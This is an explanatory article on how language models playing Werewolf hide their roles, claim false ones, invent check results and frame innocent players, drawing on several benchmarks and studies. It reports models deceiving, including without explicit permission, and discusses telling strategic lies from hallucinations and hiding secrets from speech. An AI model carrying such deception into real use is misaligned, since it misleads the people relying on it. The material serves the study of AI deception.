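# How language models playing werewolves hide their role and claim false ones

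## The rules of Werewolf and how people hide and claim roles

Werewolf is a party game of discussion and voting in which a few players secretly form a hostile team and the others try to work out who they are. Dmitry Davidoff, then a psychology student at Moscow State University, devised it in 1986 under the name Mafia, and Andrew Plotkin gave it the werewolf theme in 1997. Large language models can play it because everything a player does in public is speech or a vote. The game is useful for studying deception because the werewolves have to lie to win, and researchers know who is lying because they assign the roles.

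### Two teams, night and day

Each player starts with a secret role. The Werewolf team is a minority whose members normally know one another. Everyone else is on the Village team, where plain villagers know only their own roles. At night the werewolves agree on a victim while a few villagers use special abilities. By day the survivors hear who died, argue about it, and vote one player out. The Village team wins once it has voted out every werewolf. The Werewolf team usually wins at parity, when the living werewolves equal the other survivors in number and the village can no longer outvote them.

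*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a seven-player version with two werewolves. In this version, the village loses if it votes out one innocent player, unless somebody prevents a killing. The first night's killing leaves six players, the wrong vote leaves five, and the next killing leaves two werewolves facing two others, which ends the game.

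Some villagers hold power roles, which give them a night ability. The seer picks one player each night and learns whether that player is a werewolf or, in some versions, learns the exact role. The doctor picks one player to protect without knowing whom the werewolves will attack. Some versions call this role the guard, and in the nine-player game in *Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the guard may not protect the same player two nights running. The witch has one potion that saves the werewolves' victim and one that kills, and can use each once. Unlike the doctor, she learns each night whom the werewolves attacked, because she needs to know this to save the victim. *Multi-agent KTO* also describes a hunter, who does nothing at night but may shoot another player when he dies.

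Players therefore know very different amounts. A werewolf knows which team every player is on, but not which of the innocents is the seer. The seer learns one more player's team each night. The doctor knows whom he protected. When nobody dies in the seven-player game, the public announcement doesn't name the target, but the doctor can conclude that it was the person he protected. In one of the all-model games that Xu and colleagues print, the doctor explains this reasoning to everyone and argues that a player worth attacking is probably the seer.

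### Why a claim is cheap, and what can test it

A role claim is a public statement of one's own role, true or false. Other players cannot look at the card, so any player can say "I am the seer." A werewolf has an advantage in making this claim plausible because he knows who is innocent. He can announce that he checked an innocent player and found them clean. He made no such check, but that player knows the result is correct.

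The rules of AIWolf (2023), a long-running Japanese competition for Werewolf-playing programs, treat false role claims as a normal part of the game. They give the werewolves a private "whisper" channel and mention using it on the first day to plan such claims.

Honest players also have reason to hide their roles. A seer who comes forward is the obvious victim for the next night, and the beginners' guide from the hackathon organiser MLH leaves the seer to decide whether to reveal the role. The real seer may therefore let a false claim go uncontradicted for a whole day, and a player's silence is weak evidence about their role.

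Still, the game itself sometimes exposes a false claim, most directly when the rules reveal a player's role as they leave. In Foaster's benchmark, where models play Werewolf against each other, this happens to players who lose the daytime vote. A false seer who persuades the village to vote out an innocent player as a werewolf can therefore use that lie for only one vote, because the player's role is revealed right afterwards. Under the rules of Xu and colleagues, the roles of eliminated players stay hidden, so the same lie can last until the end of the game.

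Players can also test a role claim against rival claims. They know the line-up in advance, so if two people claim to be the only seer, at least one is lying, though the claims alone don't show which. Qi and Inaba (2024) give an example from the five-player version of the Japanese contest in *Enhancing Dialogue Generation in Werewolf Game Through Situation Analysis and Persuasion Strategies*. Agent 01 claims to be the seer and reports that Agent 05 is a werewolf, while Agent 03 claims the same role and reports that Agent 05 is human. Agent 05, a villager, knows that Agent 01 is lying but cannot prove it to the others. The model's written analysis then declares Agent 03 the true seer. That is a reasonable guess, but it does not strictly follow, because the Werewolf team has two members in this version and both could be claiming to be the seer while the real one stays silent.

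The night's result can disprove a claim to be the doctor but cannot confirm it. If a player claims to be the doctor and names the person he protected last night, and that person is dead, the claim is false. A night without a death shows that some protector guessed right, but a liar can take the credit as long as the real doctor stays silent. On most nights the doctor protects someone the werewolves did not attack, which leaves no evidence. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), an eight-player benchmark, also notes that the doctor often acts without any public proof of success.

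The hunter has the best proof of their role, since in most versions only a hunter can shoot another player on dying. But the twelve-player version in *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of model-written dialogue in Chinese Werewolf, includes a "wolf king", a werewolf who may shoot under the same rule, so a shot there doesn't prove that the player is a hunter.

### The human repertoire

People who play often have settled on a handful of ways to lie about their role, and names for several of them.

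The simplest claim is to be a villager. Several players hold that role, so another player making the same claim doesn't contradict it, and the player doesn't have to invent night results. But the claim gives the village little reason to keep the player. In a sample game from Ye and colleagues, who collected games from 17 experienced players, one speaker reasons that voting out a self-declared villager is no great loss if the accusation is wrong.

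A werewolf can go further and stay quiet, agreeing with the majority, adding little and letting others accuse each other. Xu and colleagues prompt models to play this way and call the style "quiet follower". It avoids contradictions, which matters because werewolves, as MLH's guide says, are lying from start to finish. But a player who contributes nothing gives the village no reason to trust him and has no influence when the vote turns against him.

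A false seer claim is much bolder, and Xu and colleagues call it bluffing. It can give the liar control of the vote, because the village tends to vote as a trusted seer directs. Chinese players say "Goldwater" for someone whom a seer has checked and found innocent, and "werewolf check" for someone a seer reports as a werewolf. A false seer can give out both labels. The claim is dangerous because the real seer knows immediately that it is false and may already have checked the liar. Some people enjoy the risk. An entrant in a bot-building contest writes in *Team 14 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon* that he almost always pretends to hold a power role in games of this kind, though this is only one player's account.

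If the real seer has already spoken, the same lie becomes a counter-claim, a claim to a role that another player has claimed and that only one can hold. In the Chinese speeches that Ye and colleagues reproduce, the verb for claiming a role is *tiao*, "to jump", and a counter-claim is *duitiao*, roughly "to jump against". Its purpose is to turn an accusation into one player's word against another's. The risk for the werewolf is that everyone now knows one of the two players is lying, and a village with enough time can vote out both. In a seven-player game the village doesn't have that time, because if it votes out the real seer first, the werewolves normally win that night.

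A false seer claim works better when another player supports it. In the sample game from Ye and colleagues, Player 4 falsely claimed to be the seer and reported Player 3 as a werewolf. Player 5 then falsely claimed to be the witch, apologised for not having saved the night's victim, and announced a vote against Player 3. Two later speakers accepted the witch claim, at least provisionally, and the village voted Player 3 out. The real seer was Player 1, who had checked Player 5 that first night and found a werewolf. The sample does not give Player 4's role, but the two were probably partners. Supporting a partner this way makes an accusation seem to come from two independent players. It also links them, so once the village sees through one, it is likely to vote against the other next.

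Werewolves may do the opposite and turn on their partner. Players call this bussing; Foaster writes of a werewolf who will "bus a partner". Xu and colleagues call it sacrificing and give the usual reason for it: when the village is about to vote a werewolf out anyway, a teammate who refuses to join in looks suspicious. The werewolves lose half their team, or a third of it in a nine-player game, but they can still win. In the seven-player game, a werewolf who loses a partner on the first day needs to survive only one more vote. Experienced players expect the trick. In the Chinese text of the game just described, Player 5 claims not to trust Player 4 completely, in case Players 3 and 4 are both werewolves and one is accusing the other for show.

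The same speech also mentions a "self-stabbing werewolf", a werewolf whose own team attacks him at night so that the witch will waste her healing potion on him. Player 5 used the idea as an excuse, saying that the victim had looked like a possible self-stabbing werewolf. Not all versions of the game allow this tactic, and the seven-player version of Xu and colleagues forbids werewolves to attack their own side.

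### A logged game with six people in it

Xu and colleagues recruited 160 people to play with and against their agents, and print the log of one game in which six of these people played with one model. The model was Player 5, the doctor. Among the humans, Players 0 and 4 were the werewolves, Player 1 was the seer, and Players 2, 3 and 6 were villagers.

On the first night, the werewolves killed Player 3, the seer checked Player 0 and found a werewolf, and the doctor protected itself. Player 0 spoke first in the morning, saying that he was just a villager with no information and that the seer should come forward. This request can help a werewolf because it may expose the player his team most wants to kill, but here the seer already knew that Player 0 was a werewolf. Player 1 claimed to be the seer, named Player 0 as a werewolf, and warned that the village had to find a werewolf that day or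 lose.

Player 2 set out two cases. Either Player 1 was the seer and Player 0 a werewolf, or Player 1 was a werewolf posing as the seer and framing Player 0. Player 4 then insisted that the second case was true. He said that he was the seer and that his check had shown Player 5 to be innocent, and he urged everyone to vote for Player 1.

Nobody could test any of this before the vote. Player 4's verdict that Player 5 was not a werewolf was true, and Player 4 knew this without any check. Player 5, the model, backed Player 4, saying that Player 4 had seen it was not a werewolf, and called for the village to vote out the real seer. Player 6, a human villager, objected that Player 4 could be a werewolf vouching for another player, and said that Players 4 and 5 were either on the same side "or just stupid".

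The players voted out Player 0 with three votes. Player 1, the seer, got two votes, both from the werewolves, and Player 6 got one. The vote for Player 6 came from the model, which had just urged everyone to vote out Player 1. If it had voted for Player 1, the count would have been tied at three each, and the rules break ties at random. Player 6 had also announced a vote for the seer, but then voted for Player 0. Both werewolves lost in the end, but the counter-claim came very close to working.

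That night Player 4, the remaining werewolf, killed Player 6. The seer checked Player 4, and the model used its protection on Player 4. Four players were left, and the seer could now argue for his role without relying on anyone's trust. If he were not the seer, he said, all three dead players would have been innocent and both werewolves would be among the four survivors, so the game would have ended at parity. It had not ended, so Player 0 must have been a werewolf and he must be the true seer. (Player 0's name appears beside this speech in the log, evidently by mistake, since Player 0 was already out.)

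The first half of that conclusion is sound. Werewolves cannot kill each other under these rules, so the two night victims were innocent, and only Player 0 can have been the missing werewolf. The second half is slightly less certain, because a werewolf who posed as the seer and sacrificed his partner would have produced the same situation. Player 4 lost because he had claimed in his speech the day before that Player 0 was innocent and had been framed, which everyone could now see was false. His entry in the log for that morning is empty. The other three voted him out, and the Village team won.

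### The versions that researchers use

The village in that game reached its conclusion by counting, without anyone seeing a role card. How much counting helps and how long a lie lasts both depend on the rules. In the nine-player game of Ye and colleagues, the Werewolf team wins by killing either all the plain villagers or all the villagers with special roles, so players can infer much less about who has died from the fact that play continues. Foaster states the winning condition both as parity and as outnumbering the village. In one of its logged games, a player counts two werewolves and two villagers alive with a vote still to come, and the seer's argument would have failed there.

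Speaking order also affects whether players can answer a claim or accusation before the vote. Xu and colleagues let each player speak once a day in numerical order, so the last speaker can claim to be the seer and nobody can reply until after the vote. Agarwal and colleagues have players bid from 0 to 10 for the next turn. Foaster holds three rounds of discussion each day and lets accused players speak first, so they can answer quickly. Before the first night, its players also elect a mayor, who breaks ties in the daytime vote. The election is meant to give the village some early behaviour to judge, since there is otherwise almost none on the first day.

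Other versions add roles that complicate the teams. The five-player game of the Japanese contest has a "possessed" player, a human on the werewolves' side. The possessed and the werewolf do not know each other. The seer sees the possessed as human, so a result of "human" does not show that a player is on the Village team. AIWolfDial, the contest's natural-language division, also runs thirteen-player games. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a jester, and the village loses if it votes the jester out, so voting for whoever looks most suspicious is dangerous. In February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced that Werewolf had been added to the public platform where Google DeepMind and Kaggle have models play games against each other.

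The private reasoning column in the table below has no counterpart in ordinary human play. Private reasoning is the text a model writes for itself before it speaks. The other players never see it, but researchers can log it and compare what a werewolf said with the plan behind it. The nearest human equivalent comes from Ye and colleagues, who asked their expert players to write down the thinking behind each decision.

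| Players | Where | Roles | Role public at death? | Private reasoning logged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Japanese AIWolf contest, as described by Qi and Inaba | 1 werewolf, 1 possessed, 1 seer, 2 villagers | Indirectly: the game ends at once if the village votes out the werewolf | Depends on the entrant; Qi and Inaba's agent writes an analysis before speaking |
| 6 | Foaster | 2 werewolves, 1 seer, 1 witch, 2 villagers; one player is also mayor | Yes, after a daytime vote | Yes, beside every speech |
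| 7 | Xu and colleagues | 2 werewolves, 1 seer, 1 doctor, 3 villagers | No | Yes, for the models |
| 8 | WOLF, by Agarwal and colleagues | 2 werewolves, 1 seer, 1 doctor, 4 villagers | No after a night killing; unclear after a vote | Yes |
| 8 | Kaggle Game Arena, announced by Kelly | Werewolves, seer, doctor, villagers | Unclear | Unclear |
| 9 | MaKTO, by Ye and colleagues | 3 werewolves, 1 seer, 1 witch, 1 guard or hunter, 3 villagers | Not as a rule; a hunter shows his card in order to shoot | The model writes its reasons or an outline before acting |

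## What counts as hiding a role, claiming a false one, inventing a result and framing

A werewolf can mislead the village by hiding his role, claiming a role he doesn't hold, reporting a night event that never happened, or accusing someone he knows to be innocent. People who study the game often fail to distinguish these, partly because one speech can contain all of them. A researcher who has the role cards and the record of the night can usually tell them apart.

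Hiding a role, or passive concealment, means keeping it from the other players by staying silent, being vague or claiming to be an ordinary villager, without inventing evidence. A werewolf who says "I'm just a villager" is hiding, even though the role claim is false, because the statement, like silence, gives the village nothing to test.

A false role claim in the narrower sense is a claim to a power role that the speaker doesn't hold, such as seer or doctor. These claims are hard to count by keyword because a speaker can mention a role without claiming it. In a side analysis, *Tells of a Lying Machine* put werewolves' speeches in a "fake-seer" group if they contained at least one of 20 words connected with the seer. A speech that only asked the seer to come forward could end up in that group. The paper calls the comparison preliminary because the filter doesn't check whether the speaker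 claimed the role.

An invented result is a reported investigation, rescue or other night event that did not happen as told. A werewolf who says he checked Player 5 and found her innocent has invented a result even if she is innocent, because he made no check. A real seer can also invent a result, for example by claiming to have checked a player she didn't.

Framing means presenting a player as a werewolf when the speaker is a werewolf and knows that player is innocent. A villager who accuses an innocent player is only mistaken. The definition also excludes the "possessed" player of the Japanese contest, because he doesn't know who the werewolf is and could accuse the werewolf by accident.

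Suppose Player 2 is a werewolf, Player 6 is a villager, and the village voted out an innocent player yesterday. Player 2 says: "I had no strong feelings about yesterday's vote. But I'm the seer, I checked Player 6 last night, and she's a werewolf." The remark about the vote hides his role, because he knew the victim was innocent and pretends he didn't. He then claims a false role, invents a check result, and uses it to frame Player 6.

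A player can frame someone without inventing a result about them. In the logged six-player game, Player 4 invented a check on Player 5 but framed Player 1, whom he never claimed to have checked. Judging each statement separately is therefore safer than judging whole speeches.

### "Camouflage", an early and broader notion

Researchers began with wider definitions. *Hoodwinked* (August 2023), a study of a text game resembling Mafia, treated deception as AI behaviour that systematically causes others to adopt false beliefs. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (September 2023), Xu, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, play every role in a seven-player Werewolf game. They sorted the strategic behaviour they saw into trust, confrontation, leadership and "camouflage", which meant concealing one's identity or misleading others. (They are a different team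 from the Xu and colleagues who recruited 160 people.)

In their first example, a werewolf hides its role after a night without a death by saying that, as a villager, it has nothing to share and hopes the others will tell it more. They also note that seers and witches often pose as villagers for safety, and they count camouflage on both teams. The count therefore includes cautious seers as well as werewolves who invent checks, so it doesn't measure only werewolves' lies.

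Framing doesn't have a fixed place in this scheme. In their appendix, Xu, Wang and colleagues classify making things up to accuse someone falsely as camouflage, but they also list daytime accusations under confrontation. One of their clearest cases of framing appears under leadership. A player falsely accuses Player 3 of being a werewolf, and Player 4, who is a werewolf, agrees, citing its own "observation", and calls for a vote. Player 4 knows who its teammate is, so it knows the accusation is false.

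### Telling a lie from an error

Language models also make false statements for no purpose, which researchers call hallucinations, so a model that plays a werewolf and calls itself a villager may have just lost track of its role. To distinguish the two cases, Xu, Wang and colleagues call a response a hallucination if it contradicts itself or doesn't fit what the player is doing at that moment. One example is "As the villager, I verified that Player 1 is a werewolf", which is wrong because villagers cannot verify anyone. Another is a player who chooses someone to kill when the moderator asks whom it wants to protect. A werewolf's claim to be a villager, by contrast, is coherent and helps the werewolf, and skilled human players make the same claim.

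This works as a rough filter, but it can go wrong in both directions. An incoherent sentence may be a failed attempt to deceive. If a seer had said that first example, the check would be real and the villager claim false. The guard does something similar in the full game that Xu, Wang and colleagues print, announcing that it protected Player 3 and saying in the same speech that it won't reveal its identity yet.

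A coherent falsehood can also be an honest mistake. In the same game the witch poisons Player 1, a werewolf, and the moderator announces only that Player 1 has died. A villager then says it observed that Player 1 was not a werewolf. This false claim breaks no rule of the game and contradicts nothing else in the speech, and the villager gains nothing from it.

The printed game also casts some doubt on an example of deliberate fabrication. A seer had learned at night that Player 1 was a werewolf, but in the morning it said only that it suspected Player 1 for having talked so actively. The seer could not have heard anyone talking at night, so Xu, Wang and colleagues conclude that it made up the reason to pass on its finding without exposing its role. They may be right, but in the printed game a plain villager opens the first morning by remarking that Player 1 was very quiet during the night,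 which it could not have observed either. A villager has no finding to disguise, so GPT-3.5 seems to have produced imaginary observations whether or not they were useful.

Under another definition, from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), an incorrect answer is a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one. The speaker's knowledge is easy to establish for role claims, because the prompt states the player's role. But the test doesn't fully separate lies from hallucinations, since a common definition of hallucination includes statements that contradict the model's own prompt.

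*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception without reference to intent, as a misrepresentation of the truth that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. A werewolf's claim to be a villager fits this definition. But one such statement may benefit the speaker by luck, so a researcher needs to see whether the false statements follow the speaker's interests over many games.

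*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the wording of a misleading sentence can't show whether it is a side effect of training or a strategy, because both can produce identical words. One of its recommendations is to check whether the behaviour changes when the incentive to deceive changes. In Werewolf, a simple version would compare how often werewolves and plain villagers misstate their roles, since villagers usually have less to gain.

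### The follow-up question and the renamed roles

Xu, Wang and colleagues support their reading in two other ways. In one, they interrupt the game after the model falsely claims to be a villager, remind it that it is a werewolf, and ask why it made the claim. They print a likely answer, that it is working with its teammate to eliminate the others and won't reveal its identity unless it has to. They call this strong evidence that some of the false statements are not hallucinations.

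The answer does show that the model can connect its role with a reason to hide it. But the question had already told the model that it was a werewolf and had described itself as a villager, and a model that had simply made a mistake could build a sensible explanation from those two facts. Asking a model the same kind of question after an obvious error would show whether it also comes up with a good reason then. The paper reports no such comparison and no count of answers. The reasoning a model writes before it speaks is better evidence because nobody has pointed out the lie yet, although that reasoning does not always reflect what produced the model's answer.

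The other support is a rerun in which the researchers replaced "werewolf" with irrelevant names, such as "pretty girl", and with names of opposite meaning. They report that similar behaviour still appeared, but give no figures. The rerun is meant to show whether the behaviour comes from the model's training data. It makes it unlikely that the word "werewolf" alone prompts the lying, but it can't rule out training data as the source. A game in which a secret minority kills at night and everyone votes by day is still recognisable under other names, and the model may have read many accounts of such games. The rerun is also little help in deciding whether a particular false sentence was a lie or a slip.

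### Whether the prompt asked for it

Xu, Wang and colleagues say these behaviours were not explicitly preprogrammed in the rules or prompts, and their appendix adds that they put no tips about them in the prompt when they studied them. But the prompt they publish has a passage labelled "Tips", which tells every player to be careful not to reveal its role casually "unless you're cheating other players". The wording is muddled, since a player who lies about its role isn't revealing it, but the passage advises secrecy and implies that players cheat.

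Before each daytime speech, the moderator also tells the player to decide whether to reveal its identity. Before it speaks, each model picks five questions to think about from a list prepared for its role. Every list includes a question about the consequences of revealing that role now, and the werewolves' list includes one about which player may be the seer who most threatens them.

The team may have removed the tips for the runs in which they studied strategic behaviour. The appendix allows that reading, but the published prompt includes them. Or the team may not have considered a warning about secrecy to be a tip on camouflage. Either way, the published prompt does not tell a werewolf to call itself a villager, invent a check or accuse an innocent player. The model supplied those lies itself, whether it worked them out or remembered them from its training. So the claim that nobody programmed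 the behaviour is fairly well supported for the particular lies, but poorly supported for the general idea of hiding one's role.

Agarwal and colleagues write that the role prompts in their benchmark, WOLF, require werewolves to conceal their identities and mislead others. They also write that deception in WOLF arises from each role's incentives and not from arbitrary instructions, but because the prompts require it, the benchmark can't show whether a model would deceive without being told to.

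In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) directly varied whether the prompt explicitly allowed lying, but in a different game, where agents compete over resources and can announce attacks in advance. Agents made deceptive announcements even without permission. With permission they did so more often, mostly by bluffing and diversion rather than by directly betraying a neighbour. This suggests that a phrase in a prompt can change how much models deceive without being the only cause. The study doesn't measure the size of the effect in Werewolf, where the rules themselves give players a reason to lie. That would require running the same Werewolf games with and without the tip.

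### Lying because the role requires it

Even without the tip, a werewolf can hardly reach its goal if the other players find out its role, so a model that hides its role is doing what the game assigned it to do. *Tells of a Lying Machine* calls werewolves' speech "role-prescribed strategic communication" and distinguishes it from real-world lying. A model chooses to lie, in the sense that would worry people outside the game, when it could pursue its goal honestly but deceives anyway.

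No rule makes a werewolf claim to be the seer, and it can often get through a day by being vague. When it invents the result of a seer's check, it has chosen an outright lie over vagueness. That choice is evidence about how well the model plays and how much risk it takes, but weak evidence about whether the same model would mislead a user who had given it no secret role. Shi and colleagues use the term strategic deception only for cases where a system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects its output for that reason. A werewolf's lie may meet all of these conditions, but the objective comes from the game.

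Separating the role from the instructions is also hard in practice. *Tells of a Lying Machine* describes an experiment in which six models wrote speeches for 200 places in real games where a villager had originally spoken, with the previous public discussion unchanged. The model was assigned one of three conditions: an ordinary villager told to speak normally, a werewolf told to speak as a villager, or a werewolf told to avoid suspicion. Both werewolf conditions produced more words expressing certainty than the villager condition. But each changed the model's role and its instructions together, so the difference could come from either. The experiment did not include a werewolf told only to speak normally, which would have helped separate the two.

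### WOLF's four kinds of deception

Agarwal and colleagues ask for a self-label after every public statement. The speaker privately records whether the statement was deceptive, how confident it is in that verdict, what type of deception it used, and why. There are four types:

- Omission withholds relevant information.
- Distortion exaggerates, minimises or reframes something true so that it misleads.
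- Misdirection draws attention away from the relevant facts.
- Fabrication introduces information that is entirely false.

These types describe how a statement misleads, whatever it is about. The four notions from the start of this section depend on roles and night events, so the matches below are loose and involve some judgement.

| What the player does | Example | WOLF type that fits |
|---|---|---|
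| Hides a role by silence | Doesn't speak in the debate | None, because WOLF labels only statements |
| Hides a role by vagueness | "I had no strong feelings about the vote" | Omission |
| Hides a role by a villager claim | "I'm just a villager" | Fabrication by its wording, omission by its purpose |
| Falsely claims a power role | "I'm the seer" | Fabrication |
| Invents a result | "I checked Player 6 last night" | Fabrication, or distortion if a real seer alters a real result |
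| Frames an innocent player | "Player 6 is a werewolf" | Fabrication, distortion or misdirection, depending on the argument |

A false seer claim and an invented check therefore usually get the same label, so WOLF's totals can't be used to count the werewolves' false role claims. Framing can fall under three labels. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a werewolf saying in public that "Raj's hesitation is suspicious". If Raj is innocent and did hesitate, this is framing by distortion. If the werewolf mainly wants to move the discussion away from his partner, misdirection fits just as well.

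*Triadic Werewolf* adds three labels, including one for deliberately misrepresenting one's role, capabilities or intentions. This label comes closer to describing a false role claim, but a werewolf who says "I'm the doctor" is also plainly fabricating, and the speaker gives each statement only one type. The game has no seer, so the most familiar false claim, that of being the seer, doesn't arise.

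The speaker's written reason is meant to separate deception from mistakes. One player might write that it left something out to avoid compromising its role, while another might write that it wasn't sure whether its statement was deceptive. Asking for a reason is better than asking what Xu, Wang and colleagues asked their werewolf, because it doesn't tell the model that it lied. But the model writes its explanation after speaking, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective and that asking for them may change how models play. In their games, seers, doctors and villagers also labelled many of their own statements deceptive.

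### Cases that strain the definitions

A seer who poses as a villager hides her role in the same way as a werewolf who does so. She knowingly says something false and wants the others to believe it. But she does it to stay alive for the village, and her own team would mostly approve. A definition based only on whether a statement is false and deliberate correctly counts her as a deceiver, so figures for "deception" in Werewolf mean little unless they separate the two teams.

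A werewolf's truthful claim that a villager is innocent is harder to classify. "I trust Player 5" contains nothing false if Player 5 is a villager, so it is not a lie by the standard of *How to Catch an AI Liar*. It is not framing a villager either, and the werewolf invents a result only if he says he checked. The statement still misleads the others by implying that he is guessing like everyone else, when he has known Player 5's team from the start. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of models playing the similar game *Among Us*, covers this case by counting speech that invites a wrong belief as deception. Shi and colleagues call it pragmatic distortion, meaning technically true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. (WOLF uses "distortion" differently, to mean that the speaker alters the information.) Shi and colleagues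 found that all 50 benchmarks they surveyed tested fabrication, but only three touched on pragmatic distortion, including WOLF through its misdirection label.

In partner sacrifice, a werewolf accuses his own teammate. If he says "Player 3 is a werewolf," he is telling the truth, and he isn't framing anyone, because Player 3 is guilty. If he claims to have checked Player 3 and found a werewolf, he has invented a result, even though it is correct. If he only says that Player 3 seems nervous, every word may be true, but he is still deceiving the others by letting them conclude that he and Player 3 can't be on the same team. A model that had forgotten who its partner was could make the same accusation by mistake. A researcher couldn't tell which had happened from the speech alone, but might be able to from the private reasoning written before it.

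## Passing as a villager, and the slips that expose werewolves

Passive concealment is a werewolf's natural default, since it gives the village very little to disprove. It tends to fail because the werewolf has to keep talking as if he knew less than he does.

### Lying low

The simplest way to pass as a villager is to claim to be one with nothing to share, as a GPT-3.5 werewolf did in the games of Xu, Wang and colleagues. The claim is hard to attack because most real villagers could truthfully say the same on the first morning.

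Xu and colleagues' agents use a language model to write three candidates for each daytime speech, and the prompt asks for each new one to differ strategically from those before it. In a printed example, a werewolf's first candidate is a false seer claim, the second casts suspicion on two other players, and the third holds back, saying that the player would like to observe for now and hear from everyone. The private reasoning for the third is less sensible than the speech, because the model predicts that silence will make the others suspect each other, but also that they will ask why this player isn't taking part, which would hurt the werewolf.

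Among the models in Foaster's games, grok-4-fast-reasoning is the clearest example of a werewolf that keeps a low profile. It often declines to run for mayor, speaks just enough to avoid being called silent, and agrees with suspicions others have already raised. Its Elo rating as a werewolf, a score computed from wins and losses, is 1242, behind only GPT-5 at 1508 and ahead of the more aggressive Grok-4 at 1134. The gap between the two Grok models doesn't show that quiet play is better, because they differ in more than style and each pair of models in the first tournament played only ten matches.

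The quiet style can work even against a correct accusation. In one game, the real seer announced on the first day that the model, then mayor, was a werewolf. Without claiming a power role or reporting a night result, the model called the accusation rushed and divisive, and the village voted out the seer. The same style failed against GPT-5 villagers. Their mayor announced in advance how she would break each likely tie, and the werewolf could offer only denials.

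### One Night Ultimate Werewolf

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, studied how models hide their roles in a shorter variant, One Night Ultimate Werewolf. It has one night, one discussion and one vote, and cards can change hands during the night. The Robber may swap his card with another player's and look at his new one, and the Troublemaker may swap two other players' cards without looking. Players belong to the team of the card they end up with, so someone who started as a villager may be a werewolf by morning. The models were GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

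In Jin and colleagues' system, a small policy picks a tactic before the language model writes a speech. The three tactics (giving evidence, accusing and defending) each have an honest and a deceptive form. They trained the policy on 120 games in which GPT-4 played every seat and chose its own tactics. Players whose first card was a werewolf chose a deceptive tactic for about 75% of their speeches, against about 2% for plain villagers. The werewolves' most common choice was deceptive evidence, at 39%. That category includes both players who falsely claim to be villagers and players who invent a check, so the figures don't measure how often werewolves only posed as villagers.

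In one printed example, labelled concealment, the trained agent is the Seer, not a werewolf. In its private text, it plans to keep its role secret because revealing it could make it a target. In public it says nothing about its own role and changes the subject by casting doubt on Player 2's honesty, a speech a werewolf could use unchanged. Jin and colleagues approve because the agent keeps its options open and gives the others something else to discuss.

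But the speech isn't purely passive. The agent had no evidence against Player 2, and its private text describes what it is about to say as false. (The night matches one of the two preset games in the paper, and there Player 2 really was the werewolf, so the invented suspicion was probably correct by luck.)

Jin and colleagues also calculate what it is worth to keep others unsure, in a three-player game small enough to solve. Players 1 and 2 start as werewolves and know that Player 3 is the Robber, but they don't know whether he swapped cards with one of them. Let α be the probability they give to his having swapped with nobody. In the equilibrium that Jin and colleagues derive, where no player gains by changing only his own vote, each original werewolf votes for the Robber with probability

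q = (1 − 2α) / 2α

and the Robber's expected payoff simplifies to 1 − q − q², where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. At α = 1/4 both always vote for him and he gets −1. At α = 1/2 they never do, and he gets 1. The solution holds only for values of α within that range. So whatever the Robber did at night, he does best if his speech leaves the others thinking it equally likely that he swapped and that he didn't. The theorem takes those beliefs as given, so it doesn't tell a player what to say.

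The experiments give weaker support for the idea that the trained agents won by hiding well. Jin and colleagues placed one agent in a five-player game, in whatever role it was assigned, and counted how many votes it drew. Against opponents running on Gemini, the trained agent won 70% of its 30 games and drew 1.10 votes on average, while a plainly prompted agent won 40% and drew 1.23. Against opponents running on GPT-4, the trained agent won more often, 50% to 30%, but drew slightly more votes, 1.87 to 1.73. With so few games, neither difference in votes means much.

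Jin and colleagues give another example in which an accused player responds vaguely, saying it isn't sure of its role and that nobody should believe claims too easily. They call this response logically sound because it contains no claim that others could disprove, but warn that it may look evasive.

### Thinking as a werewolf and speaking as a villager

A model playing a werewolf has its role, its partner's name and last night's victim in its context. To pass as a villager, it has to write what a player without those facts would write. A common prompt design probably makes this harder. Xu and colleagues, for example, ask for private reasoning followed by a public statement in a single reply, so the model writes its speech directly after its own notes on how to win as a werewolf.

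One of the weaker agents in the paper by Jin and colleagues, a Robber, gave itself away after swapping cards with Player 4 and becoming a werewolf. It privately concluded that it was very likely the new werewolf, then told everyone about the swap and left out only the card it had received. Anyone who knew Player 4's original card could work out that the Robber was now a werewolf.

In a complete game in the same paper, Player 4 started with the werewolf card, Player 3 saw it as the Seer, and Player 1 took it as the Robber. After a false seer claim went badly, Player 1 withdrew it and said that he had swapped with Player 4. Players 3 and 4, the only others who knew what Player 4 had held, both voted for Player 1. He and Player 5 tied for the most votes and were both eliminated, and the Village team won because this variant requires only one dead werewolf. The log doesn't include reasons for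 the votes, but it is natural to infer that they were linked to Player 1's admission.

Choosing among several speeches could filter out some remarks that expose a werewolf. Xu and colleagues introduced their three candidates for another purpose. When they asked GPT-4 to play rock-paper-scissors, it correctly reasoned that it should choose at random but then chose rock too often. They therefore trained a separate small network to pick among the candidates, rewarding it mainly for wins and penalising the werewolves whenever the village voted one of them out. This training gives the network an incentive to reject speeches that reveal the speaker's role.

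Its werewolves won 70% of their games when the trained network chose among the language model's candidate speeches. They won 61% when the language model chose, the same as when it wrote only one speech, so the extra candidates helped only when the network chose. These win rates don't show how many revealing speeches the network rejected, if any.

A designer could also ask for the reasoning and the speech in separate calls, and pass the second call only a short plan that leaves out the night's secrets. The speech then couldn't name the victim as a known fact. But without those secrets, the model might also raise subjects it should avoid, or accuse its own partner.

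### "We now know that was Diana"

The most obvious failures are knowledge slips, public remarks containing something that only a werewolf, or sometimes a witch, could know. Foaster includes several examples, nearly all following a night when nobody died.

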